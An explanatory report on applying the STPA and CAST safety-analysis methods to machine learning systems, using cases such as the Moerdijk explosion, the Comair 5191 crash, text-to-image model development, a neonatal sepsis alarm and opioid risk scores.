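# STPA and CAST applied to machine learning systems

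## How STPA and CAST work, and what they assume

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) and CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) are safety engineering methods. Engineers use STPA to find ways a system could do harm while they can still change its design. Investigators use CAST to explain why an accident happened. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed both from her theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats an accident as a failure to control how a system behaves, whether or not any part broke.

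STPA and CAST were developed around aircraft, chemical plants and the people who run them, and engineers in aviation, defence and car-making now use STPA widely. More recently, analysts have applied both methods to machine learning systems, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written out by an engineer. The methods fit these systems imperfectly, and to see where, one needs to know what an analyst does in each method.

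### Accidents as failures of control

Older methods treat an accident as a chain of events. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a bursting tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank ruptures under pressure, and flying fragments injure someone. Each event leads directly to the next, so engineers try to break a link in the chain, perhaps by using a metal that does not corrode or putting a barrier around the tank. One such method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), lists how each component can fail and with what effect. Its users can estimate how likely each failure is and combine the estimates into a figure for the whole system.

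That works well when the parts act independently and accidents come from parts breaking. But software does not wear out or snap. Leveson argues in the opening chapter of *An STPA Primer* (2013) that a program can be perfectly reliable and meet every written requirement, and still be unsafe because the requirements were wrong.

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows that a serious accident can happen without a broken part. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes it in detail. Staff were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst inside and gave off gas. An automatic protection system then closed the route to the flare, the plant's exhaust for waste gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, as the designers intended, but also trapped the gas. Pressure rose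 faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor blew up. Every safety device had worked as intended until the vessels burst, so an analyst looking for component failures would have found very few.

STAMP replaces the chain of events with a set of safety constraints. A safety constraint is a condition the system must meet to avoid a dangerous state. For example, the pressure in a reactor must stay below a certain value, or a machine's power must never be on while its access door is open. Losses occur when the parts of a system, acting together, violate a constraint. This can happen because a valve fails or because a working valve closes at the wrong moment.

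This report uses "control" in a broad engineering sense. Leveson and Thomas count redundancy and interlocks as control, along with maintenance procedures, regulation, insurance, workplace culture and the self-interest of individuals. An airline controls its pilots by issuing operating procedures, and a manager controls a team by setting its priorities. Control in this sense doesn't require obedience. Air traffic control still controls pilots even though they can refuse an instruction, sometimes for good reason.

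The basic unit of a STAMP analysis is a feedback loop in which a controller acts on a controlled process. The controller may be a person, a team, an organisation or a program. It issues control actions, such as commands, decisions or limits, and receives information back from the process as feedback. To choose its next action, the controller needs a decision rule, called the control algorithm, and a process model, which is its representation of the process's state. A person's process model is usually called a mental model, and in a program it may be only a few variables.

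Many accidents begin when a process model does not match the facts. Leveson's slides in *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems* describe a 2012 crash in Moscow in which two process models were wrong at once. A Tupolev airliner landed so softly in a crosswind that the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trip. The software's process model therefore still represented the aircraft as airborne, and the software blocked the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing but are dangerous in flight. The pilots thought the reversers were deploying as usual. With little runway left, they called for high engine power to stop sooner, but the engines pushed the aircraft forward into a highway embankment.

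Nearly everyone at Moerdijk had the same wrong model. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests.

STAMP also redefines risk: Leveson bases it on how well the controls can enforce the constraints, rather than on the probability and severity of failures. Engineers can use this definition to identify what to strengthen, but it does not give them a number to compare with a permitted accident rate, which is a drawback in industries whose regulators ask for one.

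### STPA's four steps

Leveson and Thomas teach STPA using an airliner's wheel brakes as an example, and a simplified version can show each step.

The analyst first defines the purpose of the analysis by identifying the losses to prevent. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as injury, damage, a failed mission, or a leak of sensitive information. In the brake example, the loss is death or injury. The analyst then sets the system boundary, which encloses what the analysis covers and what its users can change, and identifies hazards within it. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. The handbook separates hazards from losses because designers rarely control everything a loss depends on. For example, engineers at a nuclear plant can work to prevent or limit a leak, but they cannot control the wind direction.

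One hazard for the airliner is that it comes too close to other objects on the ground. A more specific version is that it doesn't slow down enough after landing. Inverting this hazard gives the safety constraint that the aircraft must start to decelerate within a set number of seconds after touchdown, and at no less than a set rate. Neither the hazard nor the constraint mentions brake failure. Beginners often list "brake failure" as a hazard, but the handbook advises against this because it names only one cause and draws attention away from others, such as working brakes that nobody applies.

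The analyst next draws the control structure, a hierarchical diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. In the brake example, the flight crew are at the top, an electronic brake control unit is below them, and the wheel brakes are at the bottom. The crew can arm automatic braking, brake by hand, or switch the unit off. The unit sends commands to the wheel brakes. Wheel speeds are reported back to the unit, and fault warnings to the crew. The unit is both a controller of the wheel brakes and a controlled process directed by the crew. A fuller diagram would also show the airline, air traffic control and the regulator above the crew.

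Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to expose a flaw, such as a controller that lacks the feedback it needs to act safely, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment with no way to resolve the conflict. The diagram shows only which channels exist, so the later steps examine whether they are used properly.

In the third step the analyst takes each control action in turn and looks for unsafe control actions. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a given context because it is missing, given, mistimed or of the wrong duration. With the automatic brake, the four types look like this:

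| Type | Example from the brake control unit | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No brake command after landing, though the crew have armed automatic braking | Too little deceleration after landing |
| Provided | A brake command during a normal take-off | Deceleration past the speed at which the crew must commit to taking off |
| Too early, too late or out of order | A brake command that comes too many seconds after touchdown | Too little deceleration after landing |
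| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking that ends before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | Too little deceleration after landing |

The "provided" type also includes commands of the wrong size or in the wrong direction, such as braking too weakly on landing or harder on one side than the other.

A full statement of an unsafe control action has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. For example, "The automatic brake controller (controller) provides (type) the brake command (action) during a normal take-off (context), so that the aircraft decelerates past its commitment speed (hazard)." The context matters most because it specifies when the command is unsafe, and engineers would never have included a command that was dangerous in all circumstances. The context also has to describe the real situation. "When the controller wrongly believes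 the aircraft has landed" describes a cause, and analysts don't identify causes until step four. They then turn each finished statement into a constraint on that controller, in this case that the automatic brake must not issue the brake command during a normal take-off.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, meaning there is no fifth type. An analyst can still miss contexts in which a command is dangerous, and gaps in an analysis are more likely there. Under the handbook's rules, an action stays on the list even if a backup system would probably catch it, because STPA considers the worst case and the backup may fail.

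In step four, analysts identify loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a correct one would not take effect. For example, the brake unit might send no command after landing because it has lost power, its control algorithm contains a mistake, or another controller has sent it an unsafe instruction. Its process model may also be wrong, in which case the analyst has to explain that error too. On a wet runway, the wheels can skim over the water without turning fast enough to register a landing, so the process model stays at "in the air". Or the anti-skid function may briefly bring the measured wheel speed to zero, which changes the process model to "stopped" while the aircraft is still rolling. In the second type of scenario, the unit sends the correct command but the brakes do not respond properly, perhaps because of a wiring error between them. Engineers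 turn these scenarios into requirements, design changes and test cases.

Two related methods often appear alongside STPA. STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is also based on STAMP, and analysts use it to check a written description of a planned system for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. They use FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), which was developed separately, to study how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause a bad outcome.

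### CAST's five steps

CAST uses the same loops and diagram as STPA, but it starts from a loss that has already occurred. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) lists five steps: assembling basic information, modelling the control structure, analysing each component in the loss, identifying flaws in the control structure, and creating an improvement programme. For example, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* presents an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, of the 2006 crash of Comair flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky.

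The basic information is that the crew had clearance for runway 22 but took off from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. The hazard was operation on a wrong runway, and the constraint was that the safety control structure must prevent it. Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's handbook on the method, says that investigators should describe the events at this stage without drawing conclusions or assigning blame, and keep a list of questions for later.

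Nelson's control structure runs from the flight crew up through the airline, the control tower, the airport authority and the company that supplied the charts to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator. The third step is to describe each one's safety responsibilities, its unsafe control actions, the flaws in its process model and the context in which it acted.

The crew's unsafe actions look less damning alongside the context in the rest of the entry. The crew taxied to the wrong runway, did not check their compass against the runway heading, and chatted for 40 seconds when the rules forbade conversation unrelated to the flight. But construction had altered the taxi route and their chart did not show it, and Comair had no set procedure for checking the compass against the runway. It was dark, the two runways looked much alike from where they sat, and they had heard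 that lights were out all over the airport, so an unlit runway did not seem odd. They were talking about the airline, which was in bankruptcy and was asking its pilots for large pay cuts.

CAST therefore asks why an action made sense to the person at the time. Leveson (2011) explains in *Engineering a Safer World* that after an accident, an investigator can always name something safer the person could have done, but the information that makes it obvious usually arrives only afterwards. An investigator who stops at "operator error" has learned nothing that would help the next crew, who will have the same chart and the same runways in the dark. The analyst therefore starts by assuming that people meant well and looks for what shaped their choices, such as training, fatigue, deadlines, money or the design of their tools. Leveson accepts that some people are incompetent, but thinks this is uncommon.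 When an analyst does find incompetence, the next question is why the organisation hired that person and kept them on.

The fourth step looks at the structure as a whole. In the Lexington case, this reveals problems that a study of the crew or the tower alone would miss. The airport authority relied on official notices to warn pilots that the charts were wrong. Comair received the authority's local notice by fax but left it out of the crew's flight papers, because it relied on the airport's recorded broadcast to include such notices. The tower did not include all the local notices in the broadcast. Each organisation had some reason to think that another channel would warn the pilots. The airport authority also assumed that confused pilots would complain, though it had set up no way for them to do so.

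The last step is the improvement programme. According to the Ecosyste.ms summary, it includes recommendations, but someone also has to take responsibility for each change, and the organisation needs feedback on whether the changes worked. In STAMP's terms, the investigators are adding a control loop.

### Training, reinforcement learning and agents

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. In training on data, a program adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, until the model's outputs on example inputs score well on a chosen measure, such as how often a predicted diagnosis matches the recorded one. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It acts, often in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The result is a policy, a learned rule that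 turns observations into actions.

Developers train a language model on very large collections of text to continue text, then train it further to be useful and to follow instructions. It becomes an agent when they connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and run it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as new input, and the model writes another command. The development lifecycle covers the stages from data collection through training and evaluation to deployment and monitoring.

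Machine learning systems are fairly easy to draw as control loops, but it is harder to describe what happens inside the model. A trained policy that brakes a car is a controller, and the car is its controlled process. A coding agent is also a controller, which acts on files and servers and reads back the results. Engineers who train a model are controllers too, and the model is their controlled process.

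### What STPA takes for granted

STPA's steps assume that a controller has a readable decision rule, a process model that analysts can inspect and a short list of control actions. Leveson and Thomas do not list these as assumptions, but they are implicit in the questions their handbook tells analysts to ask. A learned component may lack any of these three features.

When an analyst looks for the cause of an unsafe control action in the decision rule, the handbook separates a flawed algorithm from a sound one that someone implemented badly. An engineer can make that distinction for the brake unit by comparing the specification with the code. A trained network has no such pair of documents. Its developers specified a training objective and a set of examples, and training produced the parameters. If the network brakes too late in fog, the objective may have been wrong, the examples may have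 contained too little fog, or training may have produced a rule that merely happened to score well. Reading the parameters won't show which of these happened.

Process models raise a similar problem. Leveson writes that in software the process model may be stored in the variables that the algorithm uses to make its decisions. An engineer can look up the variable for "aircraft has landed", see what sets it, and work out how it could be wrong. A trained network may well contain an equivalent, but it has no label and may be spread over many parameters that also serve other purposes. Researchers can recover some of these internal representations, but they can't yet list them all before an analysis begins. A language-model agent often writes out its reasoning, which looks like a process model in plain English, but this written account may not match the process that produced the action.

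STPA needs a list of control actions because step three tests each command against four types of unsafe control action in many contexts. This is manageable for a brake unit with a handful of commands, but an agent with a command line can issue any command that a person can type. Analysts can group these under headings such as "run a program" or "delete a file", but the grouping is a judgement, and a broad heading can hide a dangerous case. A learned car brake is much easier in this respect, because its output may be a single number for braking force, and the handbook already covers commands that are too strong or too weak. A system can therefore meet some of the three assumptions and not others, so each is worth checking separately.

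Human controllers are opaque too, since nobody can read a pilot's decision rule, and STPA has included them from the beginning. Its first three steps hardly depend on the inside of the controller. A brake command during take-off, for example, is unsafe whether a pilot, a program or a neural network gives it. But analysts have evidence about people's decisions that they lack for networks. Pilots follow written procedures, their training is on record, their colleagues think in roughly the same way, and a surviving crew can explain what they thought was happening. Machine learning therefore causes most of its difficulty in step four, where the analyst has to explain why a controller would give an unsafe command.

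CAST has the same difficulty. Its central question, "Why did this make sense at the time?", is meant for a person, such as a pilot or a plant manager. For a trained model, it is more useful to ask the people who chose its data and objective, and those who decided it was ready for use. Some analysts have dealt with this gap by including the whole development lifecycle in the control structure, and others by running the trained policy and watching for what it does wrong.

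## Text-to-image models: the company that builds them as a control structure

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Developers train it on images paired with text, and its parameters are no easier to interpret than those of other large networks. In mid-2022, companies opened three such models to the public: Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2. The following year, researchers at McGill University in Montreal and at Google Research published an analysis that treated the company around the model as the control structure and did not examine the model's internals.

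In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied STPA and FMEA to the development and use of text-to-image models. They did not adapt either method to social or ethical harms, because they wanted to see whether the ordinary steps would find such harms.

### Six analyses of one kind of product

The researchers interviewed eight people who had worked on text-to-image models, including software engineers and managers who coordinated public demos. They also held three 90-minute workshop sessions with 15 artists who already used the models. Developers publish little about how they clean their training data, so the researchers relied on the documentation for one model, Parti.

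They analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters in a public demo, and using the demo. For the third stage, they imagined a filmmaker who sketches storyboards for a client. The lead author did an FMEA and an STPA of each stage, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis, and three co-authors commented.

| Stage | Failure modes found with FMEA | Unsafe control actions found with STPA |
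|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the demo for a storyboard | 11 | 9 |

Both columns add up to 47 by coincidence. The paper describes the analyses as a proof of concept, and more hours would presumably have made both lists longer. Readers also can't check every entry, because the appendix table headed as the full list of unsafe control actions for data preparation repeats the eight entries in the table for the filters, and most of the 22 never appear.

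### Who controls what

For data preparation, the control structure has a "responsible ML team" at the top. This team decides what a good training dataset needs and which ethical and legal considerations apply, and it sets requirements for the product team. The product team designs the filters and picks their thresholds. Below the product team, automated filters remove sensitive records, non-English text, adult content, captions that don't match their images, and captions that are mostly numbers.

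In the demo, by contrast, one classifier checks the prompt, the model generates 16 images, and another classifier checks the images. The responsible ML team designs these two filters and sets their thresholds, while the product team fine-tunes the model and limits what it can generate. Once the demo is in use, the client directs the filmmaker through requirements and goals, and the filmmaker directs the demo through prompts. An analyst can therefore ask the same four questions about a client's brief and a filter setting.

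The feedback is less complete than the control. In the paper's diagram, no results from the image filter reach the product team. If the model keeps generating images that the filter blocks, the people tuning the model may never find out and may go on setting the wrong constraints.

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes two more gaps of this kind. Model builders often work with a dataset that another group collected and processed, and what they learn about its faults does not get back to that group. Safety requirements pass from a responsible-AI analyst to a product manager and then to the data scientists, but no one reports back to the analyst on whether the finished data meet them. The paper suggests that the company may need a formal approval step for data quality.

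An analyst can find all of these gaps without knowing the model's parameters. But the diagrams show possible arrangements, assembled from interviews and public documents, so the gaps are places where a real company could look for faults, not faults found in one. The control actions analysed in the 2023 study also omit the decision to release the product. A launch date appears only as a deadline that other people miss. Executives and regulators, who could move the date, are not in the structure, although an equivalent analysis of an airliner would normally include both the airline and its regulator.

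### From a badly chosen threshold to a loss

A prompt filter like the demo's typically scores each prompt by how likely it is to ask for adult content, and the demo refuses any prompt whose score reaches a threshold. The responsible ML team commits an unsafe control action if it provides an inappropriate threshold, which can lead to a loss.

Rismani and colleagues link this action to two opposite hazards. If the threshold is too strict, the demo blocks harmless prompts and the filmmaker gets no image, which can lead to losses of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency and reputation. If the threshold is too lenient, the demo generates adult content, which they link to losses of diversity, accessibility, quality and reputation.

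In STPA's last step, the analyst asks why the team would choose such a threshold. The team may have reused one from an earlier product, which the study lists as an unsafe control action in its own right. The 2024 paper by Rismani and colleagues gives another explanation for poor filter design, which is that the responsible-AI analyst runs out of time to review the dataset before launch.

A badly set threshold for rejecting prompts could persist because complaints may not reach the people who can change it. In the FMEA tables, the product team watches for complaints about rejected prompts, but the responsible ML team sets the threshold. A company could fix this by sending the complaints, and the share of prompts refused, to the responsible ML team.

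The wording of this unsafe control action is weak by the STPA Handbook's standard, because "inappropriate" doesn't specify when the threshold is dangerous. A usable version would have to name circumstances that engineers could test, such as when the threshold is so strict that it blocks artists' requests for life drawings.

FMEA gives the same kind of mistake a numerical score. The analyst rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the three ratings. In data preparation, a wrong threshold that lets some sensitive records through scored 9 × 7 × 5, or 315. A wrong threshold that removes too much scored 112, mainly because a shrunken dataset is easy to notice. Having no filter for sensitive data scored 80, because the authors gave it the maximum severity but thought it less likely and easy to catch. Such a ranking can help a team decide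 what to fix first, though here the scores are the authors' guesses about a product they had partly imagined.

### What each method found

Both methods revealed a problem that, as far as the authors knew, nobody had discussed for image generators. A filter meant to remove foreign-language text may also remove new English words. Many of these words come from marginalised groups, so a model trained on the remaining text may fail to depict what artists from those groups ask for.

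STPA also revealed problems between teams. The responsible ML team might deliver its filtering requirements too late for the product team to act on them, and this delay could contribute to all three hazards listed for the training data: poor-quality text-image pairs, harmful content, and a lack of diversity. Nothing like it appears in the FMEA, because the requirements could arrive late even if every filter worked as specified.

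The FMEA covered the filters and the model themselves in more detail than the STPA did. Its failure modes include a prompt filter that misses Arabic written in Latin letters and a demo that takes too long to generate an image. Neither is among the unsafe control actions printed in the paper. The FMEA also produced the ranking, which is not part of STPA.

This is weak evidence about which method is better. One person led all six analyses, so an idea from one could easily have carried over into another, and Rismani and colleagues do not match the two lists item by item. The contrast also depends on what the analyst chose to list. An FMEA that included "hand over the requirements" as a step might well have identified the late delivery. Rismani and colleagues recommend using both methods, with STPA done early, while the relations between teams and components are still easy to change, and FMEA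 done by whoever runs a particular process and knows its steps.

Neither analysis examined the model's internals. The architecture proved hard to divide into components or to draw as a control structure, and was left for later research. The analyses can therefore explain why a team would choose a bad filter, but not why a model with good filters and good data would still produce a demeaning picture.

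### What practitioners thought of the methods

Unlike the 2023 study, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) asked its interviewees to judge FMEA and STPA. The interviews took place between June and August 2022, with 30 people whose work at six companies involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Only two were engineers; most were researchers, advisers or managers. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with them for ten.

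The participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring structure to work they described as improvised. Many liked that STPA starts from stakeholders and what they could lose. Several of their complaints about their own companies concerned control. Some teams assessed a component but had no power to act on what they found, and product teams were rewarded for launches.

Participants also had doubts. One product manager thought the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would need to hire a new type of person. Participants expected STPA to be harder to introduce than FMEA, since it needs more cooperation between teams and fewer people had come across anything like it. A research scientist said it was already very difficult to get anyone to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which STPA's second step requires.

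Several people asked how either method could work for a system with no defined use, and gave text-to-image models as an example. The 2023 study dealt with this by choosing one use, involving a filmmaker and a client. That makes the analysis possible, but a teacher's or political campaigner's use of the same demo would need a separate analysis.

These were first impressions, and participants ran out of time to say much about loss scenarios, the part of STPA that learned components make most difficult. Later advice on the effort required is more encouraging than the product manager's guess. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies without a structured method put one or two people on a trial covering a single threat, and estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn STPA in a few weeks.

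### Creativity and diversity as losses

The 2024 paper by Rismani and colleagues includes the storyboarding case again, alongside two medical systems. They drew on all three cases to write PHASE, a guideline for using STPA on AI. The storyboarding material seems to be the same as before, with eight interviews, a workshop of 15 people and an identical list of six losses. They divide these losses, none of which involves physical injury, into sociotechnical losses (creativity, diversity and accessibility) and performance losses (efficiency, quality and reputation).

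STPA defines a loss broadly enough to allow this, and *E-LENS* (2025), a paper on assuring the ethics of AI systems, lists loss of fairness as an example. After identifying a loss of this kind, analysts follow the same remaining steps as they would for a crash.

The difficulty starts when an analyst turns a hazard into a safety constraint. "The aircraft does not slow down enough after landing" becomes a required rate of deceleration, but "The training dataset is not diverse in representation" becomes only a requirement that the dataset be diverse. The study gives no measure or threshold for diversity, so a product team could not tell whether it had met the constraint.

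*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from part of the same research group, collected 791 measures of how well AI systems meet ethical principles, from 257 papers. About 57% assess the model, 43% assess its output, and 25% assess how people interact with that output (a measure can count more than once). Many come without guidance on what score should cause concern. If these measures are the feedback in a company's control structure, as the paper proposes, the company has more feedback about the model than about how people interact with its output.

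People also disagree about which outcomes are losses. *Generative AI in Creative Practice* (Shelby, Rismani and Rostamzadeh, 2024) reports on what appears to be the same workshop of 15 artists. These artists valued the models' glitches and thought that engineers were damaging an artistic medium by removing glitches or limiting what the models could do. One had used blurry, smudged footage from an image-generating network to convey how unstable life is, and found it truer to experience than clear film. In the STPA, low quality is a loss and an image that does not match its prompt is a hazard, but that artist could be aiming for both.

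Other artists might object to different things. All 15 participants already used the models, and the organisers recruited them through Google Arts and Culture and the artists' own contacts, so illustrators who think the technology is taking away their livelihood were not part of the discussion. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) gave 13 queer artists in the United States access to DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 to study how they challenged the norms built into the models. An analyst who started from those artists' values might well write a different list.

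More seriously, the 2023 list has no separate entry for the people who appear in the pictures. It came from the values of artists and of people who develop and evaluate the models. In their STPA, Rismani and colleagues trace harmful content in the training data to losses of accessibility, quality and reputation. Their FMEA does mention sexual images made without the subject's consent, and the damage to that person's mental health. The STPA has no separate loss for that person, so a reader could mistake the harm for a problem with the company's image.

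In 2024, Rismani and colleagues decided to treat all potential harms as valid because there was no consensus. This is fairer, but an analyst has to trace each added loss through the later steps. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that an analysis with PHASE takes expertise and time, which companies may be reluctant to commit. According to *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), practitioners who put machine learning into products seldom take steps to anticipate hazards.

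A longer list of losses also doesn't settle which should take priority when two conflict. The prompt threshold protects some people by frustrating others, and STPA has no rule for weighing one against the other. This matters less in aviation, where everyone agrees that crashes should be prevented. Rismani and colleagues had already conceded in 2022 that neither method can determine whether a technology is good for society. Their example was software that classifies people by gender, which an analyst could make slightly safer without addressing the objection that the task shouldn't be automated at all.

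STPA can still include a loss such as creativity, as long as the analyst records whose loss it is and writes constraints for both sides of the conflict. The analyst then identifies the team that sets the threshold and the information it lacks. Someone with the authority to choose the threshold must do so, and the control structure should name that person.

Later researchers have also studied teams and safeguards, but for more dangerous systems. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) cites the 2024 work among the first applications of STPA to frontier AI, the most capable models of their time. It includes the constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The image filter with a threshold left over from an earlier product would break a less demanding version of that constraint.

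## A sepsis alarm and an insulin pump: learned models in medical care

Besides storyboarding, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon's 2024 paper covers two medical systems in which a wrong output can kill. A Dutch model is meant to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A Canadian system sets insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human approving each one. Neither was in ordinary use. The insulin system was a research project, and the Dutch hospital ran its model in shadow mode, where it made predictions but doctors did not act on them.

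The lead author learned about the sepsis model from a published article and from two people who had helped build it. She had closer contact with the insulin work. Between February and August 2023, she regularly met two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom was developing dosing algorithms.

### Three boundaries around each system

Rismani and colleagues analysed each system three times, with a different system boundary each time.

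| | Sepsis alarm | Insulin system |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Death or injury of an infant; lost time; lost credibility for the doctor; loss of patient privacy | Death or injury of the patient; loss of comfort and autonomy; lost efficiency; lost money |
| Boundary 1 | Collecting and processing the training data | Designing the model and training it in simulation |
| Boundary 2 | Developing and evaluating the model | The model, glucose sensor and pump dosing a patient |
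| Boundary 3 | Doctors using the alarm | Doctors and caregivers managing the patient's diabetes |

The three boundaries for storyboarding bring the number of control diagrams to nine. None of them encloses only the model, since a boundary has to contain something that someone can control. Developers choose the training data, learning algorithm and architecture, but not the internal representation the model forms during training, which they sometimes do not understand. Rismani and colleagues therefore drew their boundaries around the decisions people make about a model and how they use it.

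This argument is weaker for the sepsis model than for the others. The paper describes it as a linear regression, which multiplies each patient measurement by a weight and adds up the results. Anyone with access to the model can read the weights and ask a doctor whether each one makes medical sense. Many reinforcement learning policies are stored in neural networks, whose weights are not as easy to interpret.

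### A training set that contains the doctor's suspicion

Late-onset sepsis begins after the first week of life, usually from bacteria in the baby's surroundings. Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023) write in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model* that its symptoms are nonspecific and that early laboratory tests have limited value and often come late. They used past patients' records to build a model that could help doctors detect sepsis sooner. Doctors who suspect sepsis often start antibiotics before a test confirms it, and antibiotics have side effects, so a false alarm can also harm an infant.

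One hazard that Rismani and colleagues list is that the training data may include features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. For example, a worried doctor may order a blood culture, a test that tries to grow bacteria from a blood sample, and the order goes into the infant's record. If the data team uses the order as an input, the model can score well on old records by detecting it. On the ward, the model would then give its warning after the doctor had become suspicious, when the warning is of little use.

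Machine learning engineers call this label leakage. Testing the model on more records from the same hospital would not reveal it, since those records contain the same clue. STPA directs attention to the decision that caused it, the data team's choice of clinical variables.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the team may have made such a choice because it did not ask doctors what data it needed or how to process that data. But their diagram for this stage includes only a data collection team, a data processing team and the manager of the hospital database. Because doctors are not in the diagram, the analysts could not have used it to identify the missing conversation and had to know from elsewhere that it should take place.

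The diagram for model development does include doctors, as collaborators of the data scientist. The problem here lies in the simulation developers use to see how the alarm would perform over time. If they assume clean data and doctors who always respond as expected, the simulated results will look better than those the hospital is likely to get.

### When an alarm becomes a command

For the ward, the analysts had to decide whether an alarm is feedback or a control action. Rismani and colleagues say this depends on the hospital's rules, and they drew both versions. An alarm the doctor may ignore is feedback, like a thermometer reading. If the doctor must act on it, it is a control action, and the warning system moves above the doctor in the hierarchy.

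| | The doctor may ignore the alarm | The doctor must act on the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the hierarchy | Doctor | Warning system |
| The alarm is | Feedback | A control action |
| Main control actions | Ordering a blood test; diagnosing and prescribing | The same two, plus the alarm |
| Where a missed alarm enters the analysis | Step four, as a reason for the doctor's mistake | Step three, as an unsafe control action |

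The model is identical in both versions, but the analysis differs because in step three of STPA the analyst examines only control actions. When the alarm is advisory, the analyst starts with a doctor who fails to order a blood test for an infected infant, and later considers a missed alarm as one possible cause. The resulting constraint applies to the doctor. When the alarm is mandatory, the analyst tests it against the four types of unsafe control action and finds that it can be missing, false, late or too frequent. The constraints then apply to the warning system, and therefore to the people who build and tune it.

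In the Dutch design a clinician always makes the final decision, as in the advisory version. Yet the 12 unsafe control actions that Rismani and colleagues report for the ward include those of the alarm, which belong to the mandatory version. This inconsistency was sensible, because an analyst who kept strictly to the advisory diagram could easily have given the alarm too little attention.

The rule is too simple, because control in Leveson and Thomas's sense does not require obedience. An alarm can be a control action without compelling anyone, provided the hospital gives it some authority, for example by making doctors justify overrides in writing. Rismani and colleagues warn that doctors who get too many false alarms may begin to ignore or disable them. Even an alarm that the hospital's rules treat as a command would then have no effect on the ward.

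### Opioid scores that doctors overrule at a cost

American doctors already use a score that falls somewhere between advisory and mandatory. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2022) applied STPA to it two years before the sepsis analysis came out. Rismani worked on both studies, so they are not independent.

Every US state has a programme that monitors prescriptions of addictive drugs. In most of these programmes, software turns a patient's record into a risk score, and doctors and pharmacists must look at the score before they prescribe or dispense certain drugs. Jatho and colleagues counted 51 programmes, including Washington DC's, and confirmed in an informal search that 27 of them used a score based on machine learning. The inputs they list include the patient's diagnoses, choice of pharmacy, arrests and method of payment, as well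 as prescriptions for pets.

A doctor may still prescribe opioids to a patient with a high score. But in the control structure that Jatho and colleagues drew, the programme also tracks doctors, including their patients' average score and the quantity of opioids they prescribe. A doctor who crosses a threshold receives a warning letter, and in some states the programme later alerts the police. Doctors can easily stay below the threshold by dropping high-scoring patients.

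Jatho and colleagues suggest looking for such behaviour by also reading each relationship backwards and asking how the person under control might influence the controller, since people in the position of a controlled process have goals of their own. With ordinary STPA questions, an analyst would consider whether the score is too high or too low. Reading the relationship backwards would lead the analyst to consider that doctors may abandon patients, and pharmacists may refuse to serve them, even when the score is accurate.

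The team took patients as the main stakeholders and began with about 30 losses, which they grouped into five:

- death, injury or disability
- unequal benefits or harms
- social or economic injury
- worse healthcare
- coerced criminality or unsafe treatment

The last of these losses covers people in pain who cannot get a prescription and turn to illegal drugs, with no doctor or pharmacist to check the dose. A list drawn up from the programme's point of view would probably have left it out.

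Jatho and colleagues also compared these losses with the model's purpose. States adopted the scores in response to overdose deaths, but Jatho and colleagues say the model is trained to reduce drug diversion, meaning the illegal distribution of prescription drugs or their use for purposes the prescriber did not intend. Less diversion saves lives only if the patients who lose their prescriptions do not switch to something more dangerous. Across the country, diversion and opioid prescribing fell as the programmes spread, while overdose deaths kept rising. Jatho and colleagues say only that these figures do not refute their worry, and the spread of illicit fentanyl could explain the rise even if the scores contributed nothing.

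The claim about the objective is uncertain too. The team had no access to the scoring system or its data, and relied on user manuals, legal requirements and other researchers' attempts to rebuild the model. Their appendix quotes the proprietors describing some inputs as "predictive of unintentional overdose death", which suggests that deaths were at least part of the target. The question was still worth asking, and asking it required only the first step of STPA and a statement of what the model optimises. Jatho and colleagues think the same check could have exposed the fault in a health-care risk score that underestimated Black patients' needs.

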